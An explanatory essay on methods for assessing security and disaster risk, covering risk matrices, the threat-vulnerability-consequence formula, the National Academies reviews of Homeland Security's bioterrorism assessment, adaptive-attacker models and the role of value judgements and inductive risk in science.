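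Organisations often fall short of the careful procedure. A National Academies committee examined how the Department of Homeland Security estimated threats to infrastructure and found an ad hoc process that relied on whichever terrorism experts were available. The committee thought that frequent turnover among the experts could help prevent bias, but it wanted the department to write down their assumptions and disagreements and track how often the assumptions proved correct. Without such a record, the department could not learn which experts to trust.

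### Matrices of likelihood and impact

A risk matrix requires much less information. Someone rates each danger's likelihood and impact, usually on a scale of three to five levels, and looks up a colour or priority in a grid. The organisation also has to decide where one level ends and the next begins, and which squares are red, yellow or green. Companies and governments use these grids for many purposes, from building projects to terrorism.

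The grid can put dangers in the wrong order even when every rating is correct. Suppose likelihood and impact are each scored from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 count as high. A danger that scores 0.51 on both is rated high on both, so it gets top priority. A danger with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 1.0 is rated low on likelihood and high on impact, so it gets middle priority. But multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.49 for the second danger, nearly twice the first danger's score of about 0.26.

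The risk analyst Cox identified this fault, among others, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He also showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth, because many hazards fall into the same square or into squares whose values overlap. He found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

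Matrices do worst when the likely dangers are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is common in security. Suppose likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A danger with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the two-by-two grid gives it the bottom priority. One with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 gets a middle priority. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.14 for the first and 0.065 for the second, so the grid ranks the smaller danger higher. It makes the same mistake with every such pair, because every danger in the bottom square has a larger product than any danger in the middle squares. Choosing at random would get half of these pairs right, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

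Better colouring helps only a little. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through Cox's proofs, starts from the modest requirement that every danger in a red square should be larger than every danger in a green one. A red square can therefore never share an edge with a green one, because a line joining dangers of equal size would slope down through both, leaving some dangers in the green square larger than some in the red. Two further rules, one against jumping straight from green to red and one about giving similar risks the same colour, leave only one possible colouring of a three-by-three grid. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right square is red, and the rest are yellow.

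In that grid, a danger in the lowest third of the likelihood scale is green no matter how severe it is. Few governments would accept this for a pandemic. If they colour that square red, they either break the rule or treat a catastrophe as worse than its expected loss suggests. The second is defensible, but it is a value judgement. Scales on which each step is ten times the last suit rare disasters better, but they still leave a lot of room for error. A square for likelihoods of 1 to 10 percent and death tolls of 100 to 1,000 covers expected losses from 1 to 100 deaths.

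Matrices have sensible uses. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, an engineer with experience of US crewed spaceflight described a five-by-five grid in which specialists define each level in specific engineering terms for each type of risk, such as a fault in the propulsion system. A board then uses the grid to decide what work the schedule needs. The definitions make the ratings less arbitrary, and the board can use the grid without treating its colours as measurements. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, rather than banning them.

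### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 2001, US security agencies adopted a formula that appears to be more exact: Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. If a station has a 10 percent chance of attack next year, an attack would succeed half the time, and a successful attack would kill 200 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200, or 10 expected deaths. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), presents this formula as a widely used approach. Engineers were already using the idea in the nineteenth century to forecast floods on the Thames.

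For a flood, analysts can find evidence for each term. The threat is the yearly chance that the river carries a given volume of water, which they estimate from records of its flow. The vulnerability is the chance that this water rises high enough to overtop or break the levee, which depends on the shape of the channel and the soil under the bank. The consequence is the damage to the buildings behind the levee. For a terrorist attack, analysts need the same three numbers but usually have no record of past attacks on that target from which to estimate the threat.

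Multiplying the terms also assumes that they vary independently. Suppose an attack on a stadium is certain, and the stadium is equally likely to be full or empty. When it is full, the guards can't check everyone, so the attack succeeds and kills 100 people. When it is empty, locked gates stop the attack, which would have killed nobody. On average, vulnerability is 0.5 and consequence is 50 deaths, so the formula gives an expected loss of 25. The true expected loss is 50, because half the time 100 people die.

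Now suppose the guards work only when the stadium is full. An attack on the full stadium always fails, and an attack on the empty one always succeeds but kills nobody. The pairs are (0, 100) and (1, 0). The averages are the same as before, so the formula still gives 25, but the true loss is zero. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The formula leaves out the covariance, which is plus 25 in the first case and minus 25 in the second. An airport with a risk of 30 and no such correlation would rank above the stadium in both cases, although the stadium is the greater danger in the first.

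In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) listed this failure among several in methods that the Department of Homeland Security used. He also objected that adding the scores of separate targets can misstate their combined risk. If either of two substations can supply a city alone, losing one harms nobody, so each scores zero, but losing both could be a disaster. He thought the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence were ambiguous and subjective, and that the formula could not show how best to spend a defence budget.

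The formula has had defenders. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, developed a similar formula for natural and human-caused hazards, defined each term clearly, and added a simple model for assets that depend on one another. Analysts can also avoid the stadium error by multiplying within each situation before averaging. Barry Ezell, a risk analyst, complained that critics relied on toy examples which might not apply to real assessments. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, and the formula does not always rank dangers correctly. But a counterexample cannot show how often real rankings are wrong, which would require data on how vulnerability and consequence vary together at real sites.

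### The 2010 review of Homeland Security

At Congress's request, a National Academies committee assessed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis and reported in 2010. It examined six models and processes. Four dealt with natural hazards, infrastructure protection, grant allocation and biological threats. The fifth was a terrorism model that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had begun developing before the department existed, and the sixth was a framework for managing risk across the whole department.

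The committee found only the department's natural-hazard models adequate for supporting decisions. It judged them near the state of the art, since they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. It did not find the other methods adequate yet, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. The Port Authority, for example, was satisfied with its terrorism model, but the committee was concerned that the model was needlessly complex and that nobody had validated it. Users can be happy with a model because it is convenient or ends arguments, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. An untested model may still be accurate, but the committee objected that officials had no way of knowing whether it was.

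The analysts' attitude made this worse. They rarely mentioned uncertainty in meetings with the committee, and some of their models looked more precise than they were. Their estimates of consequences focused on what was easiest to count and paid little attention to wider economic effects or changes in people's behaviour, which may be what terrorists most want to cause.

The department hoped eventually to compare all its dangers on one scale. The committee advised against this because a single score for terrorist attacks and natural disasters was likely to be inaccurate or misleading. It preferred to set the dangers side by side, each with its own measures and uncertainties. It was more hopeful about putting numbers on remedies. A backup generator keeps a hospital running after either a storm or a bombing, so an analyst can estimate what it would save in each case without first deciding which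 danger is bigger.

The committee found the division into threat, vulnerability and consequence generally appropriate for breaking risk down and organising information. Critics of security scientism could easily misquote this review as a rejection of the whole approach. The committee objected to multiplying the three for terrorism, where a change in one affects the others, for instance because attackers respond to defences. An official can reasonably use the three headings as a checklist. A port with weak gates and a low chance of attack needs different measures from one with strong gates and many enemies, even if both would get the same score.

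### When calculation works

The flood models succeeded because floods recur, so analysts can estimate how often a river reaches a given height, forecast the damage, and compare the forecast with the damage from the next flood. The National Academies committee distinguished verification (checking that a program does the intended calculation) from validation (checking that its results match the world). A program can pass the first test and fail the second, as in the stadium example, where a computer would multiply 0.5 by 50 correctly and still give the wrong loss.

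Even flood experts work with large uncertainties. The records for a river often cover only 50 to 100 years, so analysts have to look for traces of older floods in the landscape to estimate a once-in-1,000-years flood. Only about 20 river floods in the United States had killed 10 or more people since 1900, which makes it hard to validate forecasts of deaths. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, parts of the New Orleans defences collapsed at water levels below those they were built for, because the soil was weaker than engineers had expected. The climate also changes, and a new levee can encourage people to build behind it. The committee noted that mature assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, or more. A minister can still use such an assessment to decide that a levee is worth building if its estimated benefits are 50 times its costs, but not if they are 1.2 times its costs.

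Analysts can calculate some risks even when the event is rare. A meltdown is rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Analysts then combine these rates to estimate the risk of a meltdown. This step is the weak point, though they can partly test it against near misses and smaller accidents. A terrorist plot has fewer parts with measurable failure rates, so more of the calculation depends on experts' opinions.

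Researchers have tested such opinions by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political events from nearly 300 experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Brown and Cox cite him for the claim that the probabilities experts give for the actions of other nations and fighters tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They were arguing against the use of expert judgement in terrorism models, and they leave out Tetlock's finding that experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

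A high score can also be misleading. A US military research programme to predict international crises aimed for 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox report that an evaluation found a very simple model, which relied heavily on past conflict, could come close to the programme's targets. If 20 out of 100 countries are at war, and each year two wars start and two end, someone who predicts no change will be right about 96 countries but miss all four events that a government would want to know about. A useful forecaster therefore has to be right on average and also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

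Later evidence is more encouraging. David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with the outcomes, and reported in 2014 that the analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. From 2011 to 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, found that the best forecasters stayed good from year to year, and that training, teamwork and regular scoring improved accuracy. But most of the tournament questions had answers within months, and the forecasters saw their scores.

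The same test is much harder to apply to the chance of a catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked roughly 170 specialists and proven forecasters about pandemics, nuclear war, AI and other dangers. By 2025 it could score many of the shorter-term questions. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The most accurate participants did not differ systematically from the rest in their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so their record gave little help in choosing between the long-term estimates.

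Waiting to see what happens would also do little to show which of the two pathogen specialists is right. If the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 a year, as one estimates, there is a 95 percent chance of going 50 years without one. At the other's estimate of 1 in 20,000, that chance is more than 99 percent. Fifty years without a release would therefore be consistent with both estimates.

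## Calculating risk from an adversary who adapts

A terrorist can read an expert's estimate of where an attack is likely, or see the barriers a government built because of it, and attack somewhere else. Experts are then trying to predict a choice that depends partly on their own prediction. This problem doesn't arise with earthquakes, because estimating the chance of one has no effect on whether it happens.

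*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how a risk estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and rules out the top two, because the government may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. Revising the list doesn't help, because he would apply the same rule to the new one.

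An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the attacker has little idea which attack would work, so he attempts whichever one the government's experts think most likely to succeed. Their forecasts would match events perfectly, but a random ranking would too, because he would have followed it just the same.

The formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence can fail even when the attacker has never seen the assessment, because, as Brown and Cox point out, his chance of success depends on how patient he is. Suppose the chance of getting a bomb past a checkpoint changes daily and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker who goes ahead as soon as it reaches 0.5 will succeed three times in four on average. An attacker who waits for 0.9 will succeed 19 times in 20, but will wait about ten days instead of two. The checkpoint is the same in both cases, so an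 analyst cannot work out how vulnerable it is by studying the checkpoint alone.

### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, the government makes a mistake even though it keeps its assessment secret. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, perhaps on different port cities. Both sides know that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended city would kill 1 million people. The government can defend one city heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or defend both lightly, cutting deaths in either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so he picks whichever attack is more likely to work.

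On these figures he will choose B, and a conventional analyst would advise the government to spend everything on defending B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will, and attacks B. There is a 40 percent chance that he learns it won't, and he then tries A, which works 30 percent of the time. The two defences compare as follows:

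- Defending B alone saves 900,000 lives if he attacks B and none if he attacks A, so on average it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives.
- Defending both saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack, so on average it saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The best defence changes even though the government knows the same odds as before, because the attacker will know more when he chooses than the government does when it spends the money.

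Research does not always have this effect. Suppose the attacker can only refine the odds, so that B's chance of success turns out to be either 80 or 40 percent and A's either 35 or 25 percent. B remains the better choice even at 40 percent against A's 35, so he attacks B whatever he learns. Defending B then saves 540,000 lives on average and defending both saves 480,000, so the conventional advice is right. It would also be right if he could test B fully but A had only a 15 percent chance of success, because A, his second choice, would rarely work.

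Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and chooses A if both would work. The table compares the expected deaths in the three main cases.

| What the attacker can learn | Chance he attacks A | Chance he attacks B | Expected deaths if only B is defended | Expected deaths if both are defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
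| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last case there is a 28 percent chance that neither plan would work, in which case the attacker does nothing. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender because it is the only case in which there may be no attack, but they are wrong if risk is measured in deaths. This attacker tries less often but never fails. Without any defences, he would kill 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 for an attacker who can test nothing.

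### The bioterrorism assessment

The dispute over these examples grew out of a real assessment. In April 2004 President Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) considered three methods and chose one based mainly on probabilistic risk assessment. It completed the first assessment on 31 January 2006, according to an interim review by the National Academies.

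*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the model ranked 27 natural pathogens and one drug-resistant strain of anthrax. An event tree ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and pathogen, to the consequences. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, and computer models estimated the deaths, illnesses and economic damage. The contractor, Battelle, had borrowed the method from studies of nuclear accidents. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle's presenter called the transfer to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

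DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the review committee reported mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the model treated a terrorist group's choice of pathogen as a random event, like the failure of a valve, with a probability supplied by experts. According to the committee, that probability did not depend on how much harm the attack would do.

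In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Academies committee said it thought the rankings were probably biased by an amount that nobody could assess, and told DHS not to base decisions on them until it had corrected the faults. The committee still wanted analysts to express all uncertainty as probabilities, but it wanted them to work out the attacker's likely choices from his aims and resources instead of asking experts for them at the start.

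Five members of the committee, including Gerald Brown and the chairman, Gregory Parnell, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using airliners as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a weak illustration, because an event tree gives almost any detailed scenario a small probability, and the total over all scenarios can still be large. The more serious problem is that an analyst who leaves out al-Qaeda's desire to cause damage has no good reason to think the towers a more likely target than any other office block.

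DHS, which had seen a draft of the report, disputed most of the grounds for the verdict. DHS (2008) pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It acknowledged one mathematical error, which had no effect on the rankings, and said the committee had criticised a model of disease spread that the 2006 assessment used for only 6 of the 28 agents. DHS also said its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the possible consequences when they estimated probabilities. Outsiders could not easily check these claims because the assessment was classified. DHS said that even the scientists who peer-reviewed the committee's report could not read the assessment.

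After the report came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. The wider 2010 review still did not find the biological model adequate to support decisions, because nobody had validated it.

### The defence of probabilities

Both sides in the argument that followed had a stake in it. Brown had sat on the review committee and helped to develop one of the alternatives it proposed. Steven Bennett, who had managed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS, co-wrote the main defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010).

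Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a degree of belief. An analyst who gives an attack a 10 percent chance is summarising what she knows about the attackers, and need not think they choose at random. Officials already act on such beliefs, but usually receive them in words. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department staff had understood something much lower. A number would at least have exposed the disagreement, which extended to Kent's fellow authors. When he asked them what they had meant, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

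They concede that it is very difficult to estimate the absolute probability of an attack, but think experts can more easily compare how likely different attacks are. For example, an expert might judge a "dirty bomb" made with radioactive material from a hospital more likely than an improvised nuclear weapon, because it is easier to build. Event trees help analysts divide a huge range of possible attacks into pieces small enough to judge.

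Ezell and colleagues answer the objection that attackers adapt by arguing that analysts can base an estimate on present defences and the attackers' present aims and abilities, then make a new estimate when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural hazards in one respect, which is that every probability depends on what the analyst knows. Their example is equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which analysts expect to deter terrorists from using those missiles. But analysts can seldom tell whether attackers have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so Ezell and colleagues would often show ministers both the old and new estimates.

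They also criticise the committee's assumption that an attacker always makes the choice that best serves his aims. DHS had already objected that the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so a terrorist group could hardly be expected to know which pathogen would kill the most people. A realistic model would have to use the consequences the group expects, which are harder to discover than what the group is doing. Ezell and colleagues conclude that no single model is sufficient and that analysts should try several.

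Other specialists gave this position some support. In a letter that DHS published with its reply, Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported on a poll of seven risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods. The seven did not necessarily know the bioterrorism assessment, so they were endorsing the method in general, not the 2006 rankings.

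### What the analysts do not know

Ezell wrote in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider information they do not have. They referred to an example in their original article, which used an invented record of 2,111 past attacks. In the example, attacks of type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 percent, so the government's experts recommend better defences against A.

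The attackers know, but the experts don't, that some attackers are much more skilled than others. Elite members succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks, compared with 5 percent and 10 percent for ordinary members. B is therefore the easier attack for both groups, and it looks harder in the combined record only because the elite almost always chose A. If better defences against A led all the attackers to choose B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 percent to about 49 percent. Thinking harder about what terrorists know would not help the experts, because the experts' records don't distinguish the two groups.

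Ezell also objected that many analysts risk their lives to collect the data. Brown and Cox answered, fairly, that this does not make the estimates valid. They complained that nobody had shown the formula gives better results than chance.

But experts who suspect that an attacker knows more than they do can include that suspicion in the calculation. In the two-city example, let *p* be the probability that the attacker can test B beforehand. The expected deaths are 60,000 + 120,000*p* if the government defends only B, and 120,000 + 24,000*p* if it defends both, so defending both is better if *p* is above 0.625. This is an ordinary probabilistic analysis of the kind that Ezell and colleagues defend. It also meets the demand of Brown and Cox, who accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn but object that the usual method leaves it out. The two sides disagree less about probability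 than about whether the bioterrorism assessment had used it properly, and there the critics have the better case. DHS could say that its experts had thought about terrorists' aims, but the model did not show how the experts' probabilities would change if the defences changed.

### Letting the attacker choose

Red teaming is an alternative that requires almost no mathematics. People study an enemy's culture and tactics, then play the enemy in an exercise. The National Academies committee recommended it as a cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked, but it does not directly show which defence to buy.

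An attacker-defender model uses a rule for how the attacker chooses instead of assigning probabilities to his choices. In the version in the committee's report, the government first pays for a set of defences too large to hide. The attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack he can afford. The government then limits the damage with what it has already bought, so it can hand out a vaccine only if it has stockpiled one. Analysts find the worst attack for each affordable set of defences and choose the set whose worst attack does the least damage. In symbols, they choose the defences *d* that minimise the maximum, over all attacks *a*, of *D*(*d*, *a*) − *M*(*d*, *a*), where *D* is the expected damage and *M* is the reduction from the government's response.

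Suppose the attacker in the two-city example cannot test his plans, but can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the government defends only B, he can expect to kill 60,000 people there or 300,000 in A, so he attacks A. If it defends both, his best choice is B, where he can expect to kill 120,000. Under this model, the government should therefore defend both, and it can reach that conclusion without estimating how likely he is to attack either city.

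Analysts still have to supply the possible attacks, their chances of success, the deaths each would cause and the attacker's resources. They also have to make an assumption about his goal. The committee assumed that he wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, and cited an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. It correctly added that if the attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts, but the government may still have bought the wrong defences. If the attacker cares only about success, as in the original example, and cannot test his plans, he attacks B regardless, and defending B alone would have halved the expected deaths.

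In game theory, analysts look for a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose one guard must protect two doors, and an attack on an unguarded door would kill 100 people at the first and 50 at the second. If the guard always stands at the first door, the attacker will use the second. The guard does best by choosing at random and standing at the first door two-thirds of the time. An attack on either door would then kill about 33 people on average. In the solution, the attacker chooses the first door only one time in three, although it is the more valuable target. Here the probability of attack is a result of the calculation, and it would change if the government hired another guard.

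This solution assumes that each side knows what the other wants and can do, which is seldom true of a government and a secret group. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies this method to a security agency that monitors suspicious websites, but describes its analysis as preliminary and theoretical. The method also requires expert judgement again, this time about what the attacker wants and believes rather than which target he will choose next.

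Game theory can also represent defenders who depend on one another. The National Academies committee gave the example of Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed in 1988. By its account, the terrorists checked in the bag in Malta, where security was minimal, and staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect it because they assumed someone already had. An analyst who assessed Heathrow alone would have missed the danger.

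Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for a government that does not know what the attacker can find out. Analysts list all the attack probabilities consistent with what they do know, then choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. The three rows of the table above can serve as such a list. Defending only B could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, while defending both leads to 144,000 at most, so the government should defend both. If the attacker could in fact test nothing, defending both would lead to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B. Somebody also has to decide what belongs on the list. If good intelligence ruled out any testing, only the first row would remain and the government should defend B. If analysts include every possibility they can imagine, one far-fetched case may determine all the spending.

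All of these methods except red teaming depend on numbers, and some need a great many. Because attackers adapt, analysts cannot rely on a probability of attack that they keep fixed while the defences or the attacker's knowledge change. They can still estimate how many people a vaccine would protect, or whether a city would lose power if two substations failed together. Brown and Cox themselves want governments to calculate where spending would best keep power, water and transport running after an attack. Even a fixed probability can lead to the right decision if nothing the attacker could learn would make him switch targets, as in the first row of the table.

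## Value judgements inside a technical assessment

In the two-city example, Brown and Cox counted only deaths, gave every death the same weight and added them up. Better intelligence about the attacker would not show whether those choices were right, because they concern what matters. An assessor makes such choices at several points:

- Which harms count. A team that counts deaths may leave out injuries, lost income and loss of privacy.
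- Whose harms count. A national assessment of a pandemic may ignore deaths abroad.
- Over what period. If analysts discount future harm by 3 percent a year, 100 deaths fifty years from now count for about as much as 23 deaths today.
- How to add them up. The team can use expected deaths or the worst case, or give extra weight to people who never agreed to run the risk.
- How much evidence is enough. Somebody has to decide how sure to be before treating a danger as real.

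These choices are harder to make when the harm has no natural unit. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, which sorts AI systems by their risk to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what human dignity or fairness requires, so a regulator who wants to measure the risk to either must first choose an interpretation, then choose a metric and decide how much risk is acceptable.

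### Ranking two hazards

Suppose hazard X is a heatwave with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and Y is a pathogen release with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 500,000. X mostly kills frail people who would have lived another 5 years on average, and Y kills people who would have lived another 40. X causes more expected deaths per year than Y (10 against 5) but fewer expected years of life lost (50 against 200), so the ranking depends on which measure the assessor uses.

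| Measure | Hazard X | Hazard Y | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 5 | X |
| Deaths in the worst case | 100 | 500,000 | Y |
| Expected years of life lost a year | 50 | 200 | Y |

Experts could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which hazard is worse. Some would say a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, because it can destroy whole communities. If they count each death in Y as more than twice as bad as a death in X, Y ranks first even on expected deaths. Others would reply that each victim loses just as much no matter how many others die.

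The estimate of 1 in 100,000 for hazard Y could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody has seen Y happen. At 1 in a million, Y would cause 0.5 expected deaths a year, well below X, and at 1 in 10,000 it would cause 50, well above X. The two hazards tie at 1 in 50,000, only twice the original estimate, so it is unclear which ranks higher by expected deaths.

The worst-case ranking ignores probability, so no error in the probability can change it. This may make it attractive to a minister who distrusts the experts. But it would still put Y first if the chance were one in a trillion, and anyone who could imagine a hazard that kills 600,000 people could push Y into second place.

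### When a warning justifies action

A station manager who receives a bomb threat has to decide whether to evacuate. If she evacuates and there is no bomb, she has caused a false alarm, with a cost of *F*. If she does nothing and there is a bomb, she has missed it, with a cost of *M*. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have led to. If *p* is the probability of a bomb, evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. She should evacuate when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

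*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

At a crowded station, failing to evacuate when there is a bomb might be 99 times as bad as evacuating for a false alarm. The manager should then evacuate if the chance of a bomb is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. At a warehouse with one night guard, a miss might be only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the police put the chance of a bomb at 5 percent in both places, the station manager should evacuate and the warehouse manager should not. The police cannot tell either manager what to do from the probability alone.

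Two people can also disagree about the same station. One counts only the passengers' lost time as the harm from a false alarm, and the other adds the chance that people will ignore the next warning. The second person therefore sets a higher threshold for raising an alarm. Part of their disagreement is factual, since researchers could study how people respond to repeated alarms, but researchers can't find out from any study how many hours of delay are as bad as one death.

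### Inductive risk

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

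Other writers had argued that values enter science because scientists choose what to study and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because an opponent could reply that the choice of topic comes before the science and that prejudice is a fault to correct. But nobody can accept a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough, so that value judgement is harder to dismiss.

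The philosopher Carl Hempel named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists take such risks well before they reach a conclusion. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats.

The researchers first choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats they will treat as real. A strict level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. False positives lead to needless regulation, and false negatives leave the public exposed. The researchers could reduce both errors by using more rats, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

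Scientists then have to classify what they see. A 1978 study by scientists at Dow Chemical became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists evaluated its slides of rat livers three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about some slides and classified those by majority vote. Dioxins look safer if pathologists call all the borderline growths harmless than if they call them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

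The researchers also have to decide what to assume about doses too low to test. Some assume a threshold below which dioxins do not cause cancer, and others assume that the risk falls steadily with the dose but never reaches zero. The study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an increase in cancer of one percentage point, so it could not show which assumption was right. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

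Security analysts have to decide how to classify doubtful cases. Suppose a country has 20 serious power failures in a year, of which 3 are clearly cyberattacks, 12 are clearly accidents and 5 could be either. An analyst could report 3 attacks by counting only the clear ones, or 8 by including the doubtful cases. Using 8 instead of 3 in a risk model makes the starting attack rate nearly three times as high, and the minister who reads the result may never hear that five of the cases were doubtful.

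Douglas allows scientists to use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but never to count their wish for a conclusion to be true as evidence for it. In her account, values also matter little when scientists are almost certain or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the laboratory. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that this still gives values too large a role, because anyone who lets them help to justify a hypothesis must accept some of the questionable research practices that have made many published results impossible to reproduce. His worry is serious, since a company could describe its favourable reading of a slide as a reasonable weighing of errors. But a pathologist forbidden to use values would still have to decide how to classify a borderline growth.

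### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's assumption that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a veterinarian to monkeys. The doctor needs to be much surer that the vaccine is safe, so the laboratory cannot accept or reject the batch in a way that suits both. It should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide. In the same way, the police can give both managers the estimate of 5 percent without knowing how either weighs a false alarm against a missed bomb.

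Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. A bookmaker who offers odds of 19 to 1, for example, shows how confident he is, but need not believe that 19 to 1 is the correct figure. Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties, some possibly fatal. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and it did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without adding how probable they are.

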